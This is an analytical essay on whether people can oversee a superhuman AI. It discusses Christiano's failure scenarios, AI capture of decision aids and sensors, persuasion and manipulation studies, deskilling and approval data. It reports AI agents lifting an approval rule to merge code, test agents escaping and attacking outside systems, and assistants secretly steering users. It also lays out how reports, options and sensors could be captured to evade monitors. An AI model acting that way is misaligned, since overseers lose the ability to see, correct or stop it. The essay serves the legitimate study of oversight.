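# Whether humans can contribute to the oversight of a superhuman AI

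## The argument that people without trustworthy tools could not resist

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor and judge what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. As AI systems outperform people at more tasks, it becomes less clear what people can add, and many overseers already see an AI's work only through another AI's reports. One argument holds that this dependence is dangerous because an AI that gained control of those reports would leave people with only their own judgement, which would be too weak to resist it.

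The dependence is easiest to see in software. At Bashi AI, a London startup, AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks, such as writing and testing code) contributed to about five of every six changes to the product between July and October 2026. Each change arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code, and from October a second account had to approve it before it could enter the main version. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes how one of the two engineers he leads approved changes. Review agents read the change, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer read the agents' findings and the draft, which would go out under the engineer's name, checked whether the findings were correct, and approved or blocked the change. The engineer usually read much of the code too, but not every line. On 14 October one of the two engineers approved eight linked changes,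 all built by agents, within ten minutes. The combined change was 1,325 lines across 56 files. The records do not show how closely the engineer examined it.

At least some of these reviews were more than rubber-stamping. On another agent-built change, the engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs although the automated checks had passed. But Manji points out that reviewing an agent's findings does not reveal the problems the agent missed, so the engineer may end up with the same blind spots. Some changes received even less human review. For 71 of the 263 changes that entered the main version from 3 to 16 October, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's own account. Manji had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which was which.

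The review agents are decision aids, which are systems that gather, filter, summarise or recommend before a person decides. News feeds and automated intelligence briefings are decision aids too. Unaided judgement is what people can work out with colleagues, books and ordinary instruments, but without AI help they have reason to trust. Someone with a chatbot they cannot trust therefore counts as unaided.

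### Superhuman at what?

A superhuman AI is one that outperforms the best human experts at particular tasks, so the term's meaning depends on the tasks. A chess program is superhuman at one task, and its play is easy to judge. As Leike points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to fellow alignment researchers, an onlooker can see who won without understanding the strategy. An AI that was superhuman at nearly everything would also beat people at the kinds of tasks that would decide a conflict, such as persuading, planning, breaking into computers and checking the work of other AI systems. The argument does not require an AI this capable, though. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that control can also become inadequate if people deploy more limited systems widely enough or connect them to consequential decisions.

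At the end of 2026, AI is somewhere between the two. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports that AI was writing more than four fifths of the new code at one leading developer by May 2026, but that the developer's model led only 26 percent of its in-house research and development tasks by August. These are the company's own figures, and they measure how much of the work AI does, not whether it beats the best experts.

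Code-breaking may be a clearer case. On 3 December, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197*, an issue of his newsletter, that the US government and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. He took this as a reminder that AI will crack things nobody had listed in advance, though he was still waiting for the details. In the same issue he judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be highly intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness. A few weeks earlier, in *AI #195*, he had written that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. So the condition the argument describes partly holds. People already rely on the aids, and AI outperforms people at some tasks, but nobody has shown a system that outperforms them at nearly all tasks.

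### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. People come to rely on AI systems to perceive what is happening and to decide what to do about it.
2. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, gains control of those decision aids.
3. Unaided judgement can neither detect what this AI is doing nor outplay it.
4. So people's resistance fails.

The claim that people increasingly rely on AI is empirical, and researchers can measure that reliance in software development. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub and found no recorded review for 61 percent. Of those with a review, 59 percent were reviewed only by AI systems and 10 percent only by people. These figures may understate human review, since a developer may have read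 the code before proposing it without leaving a record, and they vary a lot between projects. In projects that also had human-written pull requests, agent-written ones went without review less often than human-written ones (29 against 35 percent), and AI was the only reviewer for more than half of the reviewed changes of either kind. People in those projects seem to rely on AI reviewers whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, call the pattern in which one AI writes and another reviews "closed-loop AI review", and they also caution that a person may have looked at the code without the data showing it.

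The companies that build these systems work in the same way. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes the company's model Claude as the primary creator and reviewer of its code, while engineers set the intent and own the final approval. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, only 16 percent of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments before it introduced AI reviewers, compared with 54 percent now. People come to depend on this kind of aid in large part because it does work that they had not been doing.

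People can also check only part of what an agent does. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Running a command or reading a file of passwords can do harm that doesn't appear in the code. The programmer Simon Willison says that agents also write convincing-looking descriptions of their own changes, and that people need to review those too.

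Premise 2, the capture of the aids, combines three claims: that a misaligned AI exists, that it can reach the aids, and that it reaches enough of them to leave people with nothing they can trust. Whether such an AI will arise is an open empirical question. Reaching the aids may be the easiest of these steps. At Bashi AI the agents worked through Manji's account, which could change the approval rule. On 25 September an agent lifted that rule for administrators, and it and its helpers merged nine changes before restoring the rule. Manji gives no sign that the agents had goals of their own, but an AI that did could have used the same access without breaking in.

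An AI's capture of people's tools matters only to the extent that people rely on those tools, because the AI gains little from taking over an adviser nobody listens to. The capture also has to be nearly complete for the argument to hold. If people still have some trustworthy tools, Katja Grace's objection applies, which is that the AI should be compared with people who have tools.

The weakness of unaided judgement is harder to test because it concerns contests with systems that do not exist yet. The closest test so far came in July 2026, when more than 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test environment broke out, coordinated with one another and attacked outside systems. The National Law Review article notes that no agent alerted a researcher, and that the developer noticed nothing until another AI company, one of the targets, began tracking the attack. This counts against the idea that the people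 nearest to a system will see trouble first. But an outside company did notice, and the agents were trying to pass a test rather than defeat anyone.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems degrades the skills needed to oversee them. If they are right, people who had to fall back on their own judgement in a crisis would judge less well than they did before they started using AI aids, and their judgement would get worse the longer they used the aids without a crisis.

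Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if detecting and outplaying are the only ways to resist, and there may be others. People might have limited what the system could access before any conflict began, or kept the power to disconnect it without needing to understand it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step in an argument of this kind needs its own support, and that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace what they delegated to. The GitHub figures are decent evidence that people rely on AI reviewers, but not that a misaligned AI will capture those reviewers.

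### Christiano's two failures

The argument goes back to Paul Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like*, on the forum LessWrong. Christiano is an alignment researcher who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. His post describes a world where companies, police forces and ministries already use many AI systems when things go wrong, which can happen gradually or suddenly. He wrote it to counter the stock image of one malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise.

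The gradual failure begins because some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whatever works, but trial and error can't show how to help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick result tells the helper whether they have succeeded. Machine learning makes people far better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure and helps much less with the rest. So people give AI systems proxies for what they care about, such as profit or the number of complaints against the police, and over time the proxies stop tracking the real goals. Complaints fall because the system suppresses them, and investors who want to change the world end up with advisers who manipulate them into believing that they have. For a while people notice and correct the measures, but eventually the corrections become too complicated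 for human reasoning, and people automate those as well. Christiano thinks there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In this version, the decision aids become untrustworthy because each does well at what people measured, not because an AI takes control of them. Premise 2 then holds only loosely, since the aids serve ends nobody intended but there is no adversary behind them.

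The sudden failure does involve an adversary, a system that seeks influence for its own purposes. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and such a system would score well because doing so is a good way to gain influence. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce these systems. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is specific. But training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to be effective. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

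He then asks what could suppress influence-seekers. He calls such defences immune systems, and his argument rests mainly on the claim that a defence works only if it has some epistemic advantage over what it is meant to suppress, meaning that it can detect things the other side cannot hide. Suppose an organisation gives more power to the systems that seem well behaved. A system that understands this will seem well behaved, so the test will select for systems that are good at appearing that way. Once influence-seekers can outthink a defence, they can avoid it and perhaps corrupt it. If AI systems are more sophisticated than people, then people cannot be the defence, so it must be automated. If much of that automation is done with machine learning, the defence is produced by the same process as the systems it guards against and is under the same pressure towards influence-seeking.

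This argument is not conclusive. An epistemic advantage can come from better access to information rather than greater intelligence. For example, an auditor with a key to every filing cabinet can catch an embezzler who is the better accountant. Defences under the same pressure also will not necessarily fail, let alone all at once.

The last step concerns timing. As long as people could recover from a failure, an influence-seeking system does best by being useful and looking harmless. That changes once society is so dependent on automation that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could trigger such a failure. Christiano writes that it is hard to see how "unaided humans" could remain robust at this point unless there is an explicit, large-scale effort to reduce dependence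 on brittle machines, which he expects to be expensive.

He did not think this the most likely future either. In the comments below the post, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even in outcomes where they fail, he expected people typically to have AI systems that help defend them against other AI systems, at least until quite late. Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that such a halfway state would last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it at once to build better AI and repair the damage, while people who had lost the power to repair things would go on to lose nearly everything. If Shulman is right, the outcome depends largely on whether people have any trustworthy AI at the critical time.

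Christiano has since become more alarmed. In lectures from November 2026 (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He says that no quantitative model supports this or any other number. By a takeover he means that AI systems are in control and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The definition therefore includes failed resistance, and his estimate covers the whole chain of premises, with no separate figure for how people would fare once a conflict had begun.

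### When a person makes a difference

A person contributes meaningfully to the oversight of a superhuman AI if removing them, while changing nothing else, would make the outcome worse. If *L* is the expected harm with the person and *L*₀ the expected harm without them, their contribution is *L*₀ − *L*, and it is meaningful when it is greater than zero.

This removal test is close to the standard in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which judges human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper also warns that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases, so their net effect can be harmful. In its view, it is worse to make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of control. Someone who is wrong more often than the AI can still pass the removal test if they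 catch a few serious errors that it would have missed and do less damage elsewhere than they prevent. How often that happens, and how much people improve on capable machines, varies with the task.

The same person can pass the test on one task and fail it on another. Without the Bashi AI engineer who caught the unreliable test, the fault would have stayed in place. But the same engineer also had to reapprove changes after updates that altered nothing of substance, and described the effort as close to zero. Removing the engineer from that step would probably have done no harm. It therefore makes more sense to apply the test separately to five tasks (noticing, judging, deciding, stopping, and saying what is wanted) than to "the human in the loop" as a whole.

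Noticing means picking out what deserves attention from everything a system does, and this is what failed at OpenAI in July. Judging means working out whether a piece of work is good or a claim is true. Leike worries mainly about judging. He says that AI takes on harder tasks as it progresses, but people do not become able to reliably evaluate harder tasks. His remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI more capable than they are, though he concedes that it soon becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant. This is a milder form of premise 2, since an assistant can mislead people even if no one has captured it.

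A person can make good decisions using someone else's judgement, as managers do all the time. The Bashi AI engineer described the work as shifting from reading code to deciding what to block or approve, what to follow up, and in what order. A decision has an effect only if the person can stop the work, and stopping can fail even when everything before it went right. On 16 October the engineer approved two changes on condition that a particular fix was included. The platform treated both as ordinary approvals, and the changes went through without the fix. Two days earlier, an agent had merged seven changes into working branches in 58 seconds. The required tests for six of them did not start until about eight to eleven minutes later. No person watching could have stepped in, although the combined change still needed another approval before it reached the main version.

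Saying what they want seems to be the task people could keep the longest. Leike aims for machines to do all the cognitive labour of evaluation while people express their preferences. He does not think expressing them would be easy, because a person has to understand a complex situation to have a sensible preference about it. He wants AI systems to supply that understanding. An AI that controlled these systems could therefore influence what people asked for as well as what they saw.

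## What an AI gains by controlling the advice people act on

A decision aid can shape a decision through what it measures, what it reports, which options it offers, how it argues for them, and how it carries out the resulting order. An AI that controlled all of these would hardly need to persuade anyone. If it controlled only some, it would have to work around whatever people could still find out for themselves.

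### From measurement to execution

A mayor who wants less crime and runs the city's police with the help of AI cannot observe crime directly, and so relies on the number of crimes people report. In his 2019 post, Christiano used the gap between reported and actual crime as an example of an easy measure diverging from the real goal. Donald Hobson, a commenter on the post, described how a system meant to lower the crime rate could simply make the report forms longer, so that fewer people fill them in. The mayor would still receive an accurate count of the completed forms, and an auditor who compared the figures with the forms would find nothing wrong. Someone would have to ask the victims to find the missing crimes.

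Control over reporting lets the AI omit or alter what the instruments recorded. Christiano expects systems that aim to make people feel secure would eventually hide information about police failures. The true record still exists, so a person with access to the raw data can compare it with the summary. A false report is therefore easier to catch than a bad measure, but checking it requires the work that the AI was supposed to save.

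The AI can also influence a decision by choosing which options to present. Suppose there are ten workable plans and the AI offers the mayor three. Even if the mayor compares them carefully and chooses freely, the result can be no better than the best of the three. If one of the missing plans would have returned some police work to human officers, the AI has prevented it without arguing against it. Good judgement helps little here, because the mayor can apply it only to the plans presented. A mayor who knows policing can propose a plan that isn't on the list, but people may lose that knowledge if they rely on AI for long enough.

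The AI also describes the merits and risks of each plan it offers. Researchers have tested this kind of influence far more than the others, probably because it is easy to study in an experiment.

Finally, someone or something has to carry out the decision. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order, find it ignored, and then run into the same problem with their emergency response. An AI that controls this step has little need to control the earlier ones, since the leaders' decisions no longer matter. But open disobedience is easy to notice, because the leaders can compare what they ordered with what happened. An AI that also wrote the reports could hide the difference for a while, so control of one step is more useful when combined with control of another.

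An AI may be able to do severe harm by controlling the advice on a single decision, if that decision is consequential enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not do severe harm by secretly working against its developers. DeepMind had reasoned that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers reply that one change accepted under ordinary oversight can be enough. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both were accidents, so they show how much damage can follow from one approval, but not how easily an AI could obtain that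 approval. Still, a misaligned AI could give excellent advice for years and mislead people only about the one approval it needed.

### What one honest source is worth

We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out what the AI gains. The new odds that something is wrong are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if something is wrong than if nothing is.

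Suppose a person overseeing an AI system thinks there is a 10 percent chance that something is seriously wrong with it. If the AI controls the report that person receives, the report will read "all is well" whether or not that is true. The report therefore gives the person no reason to change the 10 percent estimate.

An added independent check might raise an alarm in 70 percent of the cases where something is wrong and in 10 percent of the cases where nothing is. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a real problem, and 70 of those would set off the alarm. The other 900 would produce 90 false alarms. A single alarm therefore raises the chance of a real problem from 10 to 44 percent (70 of 160). A second independent check with the same error rates would sound in 49 of the 70 real cases and 9 of the 90 false ones, so if both sound, the chance is 84 percent (49 of 58). But if the second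 alarm copies the first, it sounds in all 160 cases and the chance stays at 44 percent. Something close to this could happen if both checks are AI systems that tend to make the same mistakes.

The captured report changes nothing only if the person knows it is worthless. Suppose instead that they believe it comes from an honest check with the error rates above. An honest check would give no warning in 30 percent of the bad cases and 90 percent of the good ones. So a person who sees no warning lowers the chance they give to a bad case from 10 percent to about 4, which leaves them worse informed than if they'd had no report.

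| What the person has seen | Their estimate that something is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| "All is well" from a report they know is captured | 10% |
| "All is well" from a captured report they believe is honest | 4% |
| One independent alarm | 44% |
| One independent alarm and a copy of it | 44% |
| Two independent alarms | 84% |
| One independent alarm, contradicted by one captured report they believe is honest | 21% |
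| One independent alarm, contradicted by two such reports | 8% |

The last two rows matter for what people do. Suppose that stopping the system does a quarter as much harm as the problem it would prevent, so stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a problem is above 25 percent. One honest alarm justifies stopping. But if a captured report that the person trusts contradicts the alarm, they let the system keep running. After two such reports, they think a problem is less likely than they did at the start, even though the honest check worked.

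The outcome depends mostly on whether any channel remains uncaptured, and then on whether people know which one it is. If they know, a single alarm from that channel puts their estimate at 44 percent however many captured reports contradict it, but otherwise the captured reports can outweigh it. Premise 2 of the argument therefore doesn't have to claim that the AI captures every source, only that it captures enough of the trusted ones and that people cannot tell which ones are captured. A city or a company can protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping one source that no AI can alter and making sure that everyone knows which it is.

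Real checks seldom have known error rates, and nobody knows the right starting figure. The example is useful for showing the direction and rough size of the changes.

### Experiments on persuasion

The best evidence on how well AI argues comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

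The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than that. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this training, the debaters were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

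The AI seems to have won by making more factual claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the coached debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than they did. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims they heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

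An organisation could therefore partly defend itself by limiting the length and speed of an AI's advice. This might remove much of the AI's advantage, though people would still face an adviser as persuasive as a champion debater. Knowing that the adviser is an AI may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

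In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading would be a serious obstacle for an AI that wanted to change people's beliefs permanently, but much less of one for a decision aid, which can advise people again the next day or may need their agreement only once. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations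 would sustain the effect.

### Deciding with a manipulative assistant

The persuaders in those chats argued for one side, but a captured decision aid would more likely appear to be helping people make their own choice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of influence on 233 people. Participants worked through imagined situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work, each with one good option and three that were harmful in different ways. They rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

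The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. In the financial situations, about 60 percent of ratings shifted towards a harmful option with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28 percent with the helpful one according to the paper's results section, or 36 percent according to its abstract. In the emotional situations, about 42 percent shifted with the manipulative assistants and 13 percent with the helpful one. The list of strategies did not significantly change how often ratings shifted.

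Most participants still rated the manipulative assistants as helpful, so an AI can apparently sway people's decisions without most of them noticing. But in the financial situations, 13 to 29 percent of those with a manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, and nobody with the helpful assistant did.

These results are a poor guide to how an overseer would do against a captured aid, because the people in the experiments had no good independent source. Sabour and colleagues gave the products no names or brands, so participants could not look them up, and in the persuasion study nobody in the conversation argued the other side. In terms of the table above, the experiments tested people who had one channel and no particular reason to distrust it. They also had little at stake, since the choices with the assistant were imaginary and the most a participant could give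 away in the persuasion study was £1. Someone deciding whether to shut down a powerful AI system would have colleagues, raw logs and strong reasons to check the aid's advice.

Limited evidence suggests that people's own knowledge helps. People in the emotional situations, who could draw on their experience of friends and bosses, kept a good initial choice more often than people in the financial ones (30 versus 13 percent). The AI's lead over human persuaders was also slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Neither comparison isolates the effect of an independent source. An experiment that gave half its participants such a source would be more informative than another demonstration that AI persuades.

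In another respect, the experiments understate what an AI could gain, because the AI controlled only the argument. Everyone saw the same four options with the same descriptions, and no assistant could alter the facts or ignore the decision. A captured aid could do both, and it might run on a much more capable model than GPT-4o.

### Training for approval

An aid can also mislead people without any hidden aim, because of how its developers trained it. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people rating a model's answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to get high scores from it. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this training could reward answers that only look right, which is Christiano's gradual failure on a small scale.

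Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens in practice. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the output. For the stories, 35 evaluators saw the full text, the question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests.

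Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while the models' accuracy barely changed. Evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the story task and from 30 to 48 percent in programming. The evaluators had an independent source, since they could read the story or run the program. But the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is far more than most people can read in three minutes. And training had rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple tests evaluators wrote. An independent source is of limited use if people lack the time to consult it or if the AI has learned what they will check.

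The result has not held up well as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. During training, the software cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave the story to both that model and the reward model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. Under the old restrictions, training taught the newer model very little but did not lower its accuracy.

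They reran only one version of the story task and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's team answered that the restrictions were deliberate, because real evaluators often have limited information too. But their paper never mentioned the restrictions, which made the task close to impossible. It therefore seems wrong to cite the study as proof that standard training makes models deceptive.

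A narrower finding still applies directly to captured advice. If the judge sees only the argument and the model cannot find out the truth, training for approval makes answers more convincing but no more correct. When both could read the story, the same kind of training mostly improved the answers. Because Chandna and colleagues gave both the story at the same time, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better-informed judge.

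### Would anyone notice the capture?

So far the channels have been treated as already captured, but an AI would first have to capture them, and people or other AI systems might catch it while it tried. In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, he and Carl Shulman argued about this in terms of sensors, meaning the cameras and other instruments through which people see the world.

Christiano had suggested that developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people by training them to take actions whose results people would rate as acceptable on video. Shulman replied with an earlier passage in which Christiano argued that an AI trying to make the sensors show good things can either make the world good or control what reaches the sensors, and that the latter is usually easier. People might check the AI's actions for signs of tampering, but that becomes hopeless once its plans are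 complicated. For example, it could have an outside accomplice do the tampering.

Christiano replied that most plausible ways of corrupting the sensors involve intermediate steps containing hints that a weaker AI could recognise. The tampering would then earn a low reward, and training would steer the system away from it. To replace a camera's picture, for instance, an AI has to gain access to the camera, prepare a false feed and switch it in. The weaker AI only needs to find one of these steps odd, even if it doesn't understand the whole plan. Christiano added, "Eventually this will break down, but it seems quite late."

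The arithmetic partly supports his reply. If a plan has five stages and a weak watcher has a 20 percent chance of spotting each one, it has a 67 percent chance of spotting at least one. But that assumes the chances are independent. If the watcher misses the first stage because it doesn't understand the method, it will probably miss the others too, and the figure could be as low as 20 percent. False alarms add up in the same way. A watcher that wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless stages would flag about 41 percent of harmless five-stage plans, and people who see that many false alarms may stop responding.

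Hobson made a related point about learning by trial and error. People would quickly see through the longer crime forms, and the system would need many failures and repairs before it found a method that nobody noticed. This is reassuring about the early attempts, but every repair removes a method people can detect and leaves the ones they can't, which pushes the system towards subtler methods. The outcome depends on whether training makes the system honest before it makes the system good at hiding, which nobody knows how to predict.

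Shulman also asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no AI company would build a system with this weakness. Christiano said that his view depended instead on people having access to some AI that behaves well. His view therefore relies heavily on this watcher, which is itself a decision aid that a misaligned AI could try to capture. Shulman's doubt that a halfway state would last also applies to the watchers.

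The hints also have to reach somebody who is looking for them, which did not happen inside OpenAI during its agents' attack in July 2026. Capture may begin without any tampering for a watcher to find. The review of DeepMind's safety case describes a slower route in which people come to rely too heavily on AI and let their safeguards weaken, and a later model exploits the gaps.

Even sensors that nobody had tampered with would not reveal every problem. Christiano thought that in his gradual failure scenario, the videos would still look fine after things had gone deeply wrong, because recognizing the problem would require understanding complicated facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension.

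## What people can still do without help from AI

The argument's third premise, that unaided judgement is too weak, is hard to test directly, but psychologists have studied for decades how people cope when a machine they supervise goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why they often cope badly, writing about chemical plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. The operators therefore face the rare, hard cases without the routine work that used to prepare them.

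People need practice to take over when a machine fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched the controls for months may be inexperienced again. If a reading then looks strange, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant or their own handling of it is at fault. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Software may be at a similar stage now, since most of the engineers who review code written by AI agents learned by writing their own.

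Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Between failures, the operator's job is to watch. Bainbridge cited research that found even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The system therefore needs an alarm, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log is a poor remedy, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator faces a deeper problem. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person can and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check those decisions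 as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task" if the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough.

This is close to premise 3, although nothing in the plants she wrote about was trying to deceive anyone. But she also thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had enough time. On her account, unaided people fail largely because they are rushed and out of practice, and organisations have some control over both.

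### Losing practice

Later experiments support much of what Bainbridge argued. Wickens and three colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies in a 2013 meta-analysis, which Wickens summarises in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*. They found that the more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. A machine that only filters information does less of the task than one that diagnoses the problem, recommends an action or carries it out.

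People who rely on a machine may stop watching the process it controls and miss a failure. They may also follow its recommendations without properly checking the data behind them, a tendency called automation bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator research in which pilots had error rates of around 55 percent, even when the information needed to catch the machine's mistake was available to them. Even people who notice a failure may misunderstand what the machine was doing and intervene wrongly or too late.

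Very reliable machines make this worse because people rarely see them fail. If a machine fails once in 1,000 uses, someone who has used it 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of never having seen it fail. Distrust is only a partial defence. Wickens notes that people's trust in a machine is often only weakly related to how much they depend on it, since they will use a machine they distrust if they are busy or their employer requires it.

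He suggests giving machines less of the task, which reduces the harm from failures but also gives up some of the benefit. He also suggests making the machine's workings more visible, which reduced the harm from failures in 12 of the 15 studies he reviewed and increased it in none. Some versions of this would not help if an AI controlled the decision aid, because the AI could also control the confidence and reasons the aid displays. Showing people the raw data is safer, as long as the AI cannot alter it.

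A study of doctors suggests that people may lose skill within months of starting to work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel but still performed some examinations without it. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

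This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The clinics performed many more examinations in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths anyway. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. A stronger test would assign some doctors at random to work with AI for several months and then compare everyone's unaided performance. Even if AI caused the whole fall, which is serious for patients, the doctors kept about four-fifths of their earlier detection rate.

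### Approving an agent's requests

Many people now oversee AI agents by answering their requests for permission to do things like run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests. That seems like rubber-stamping. Wu and colleagues similarly found that many developers who review code carefully still approve some actions without a close look.

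But the approval rate alone doesn't show how well people oversee the agent. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect overseer would approve 99 percent. Someone who approves 93 percent might be refusing every harmful request along with a few harmless ones, or might be refusing at random and letting nearly all the harmful ones through. Telling these apart requires knowing the share of harmful requests that people refuse, and ordinary usage records seldom show which requests were harmful.

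An employer could measure this by slipping in requests that look dangerous but do nothing. Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would then stop trusting it. Wickens' alternative is to let people experience a failure during training, so that they have seen one before it happens at work. Test requests might fit better in training too, though people who know they are in training will probably look more closely than they would during normal work.

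### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, including certain systems used in education and the courts, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

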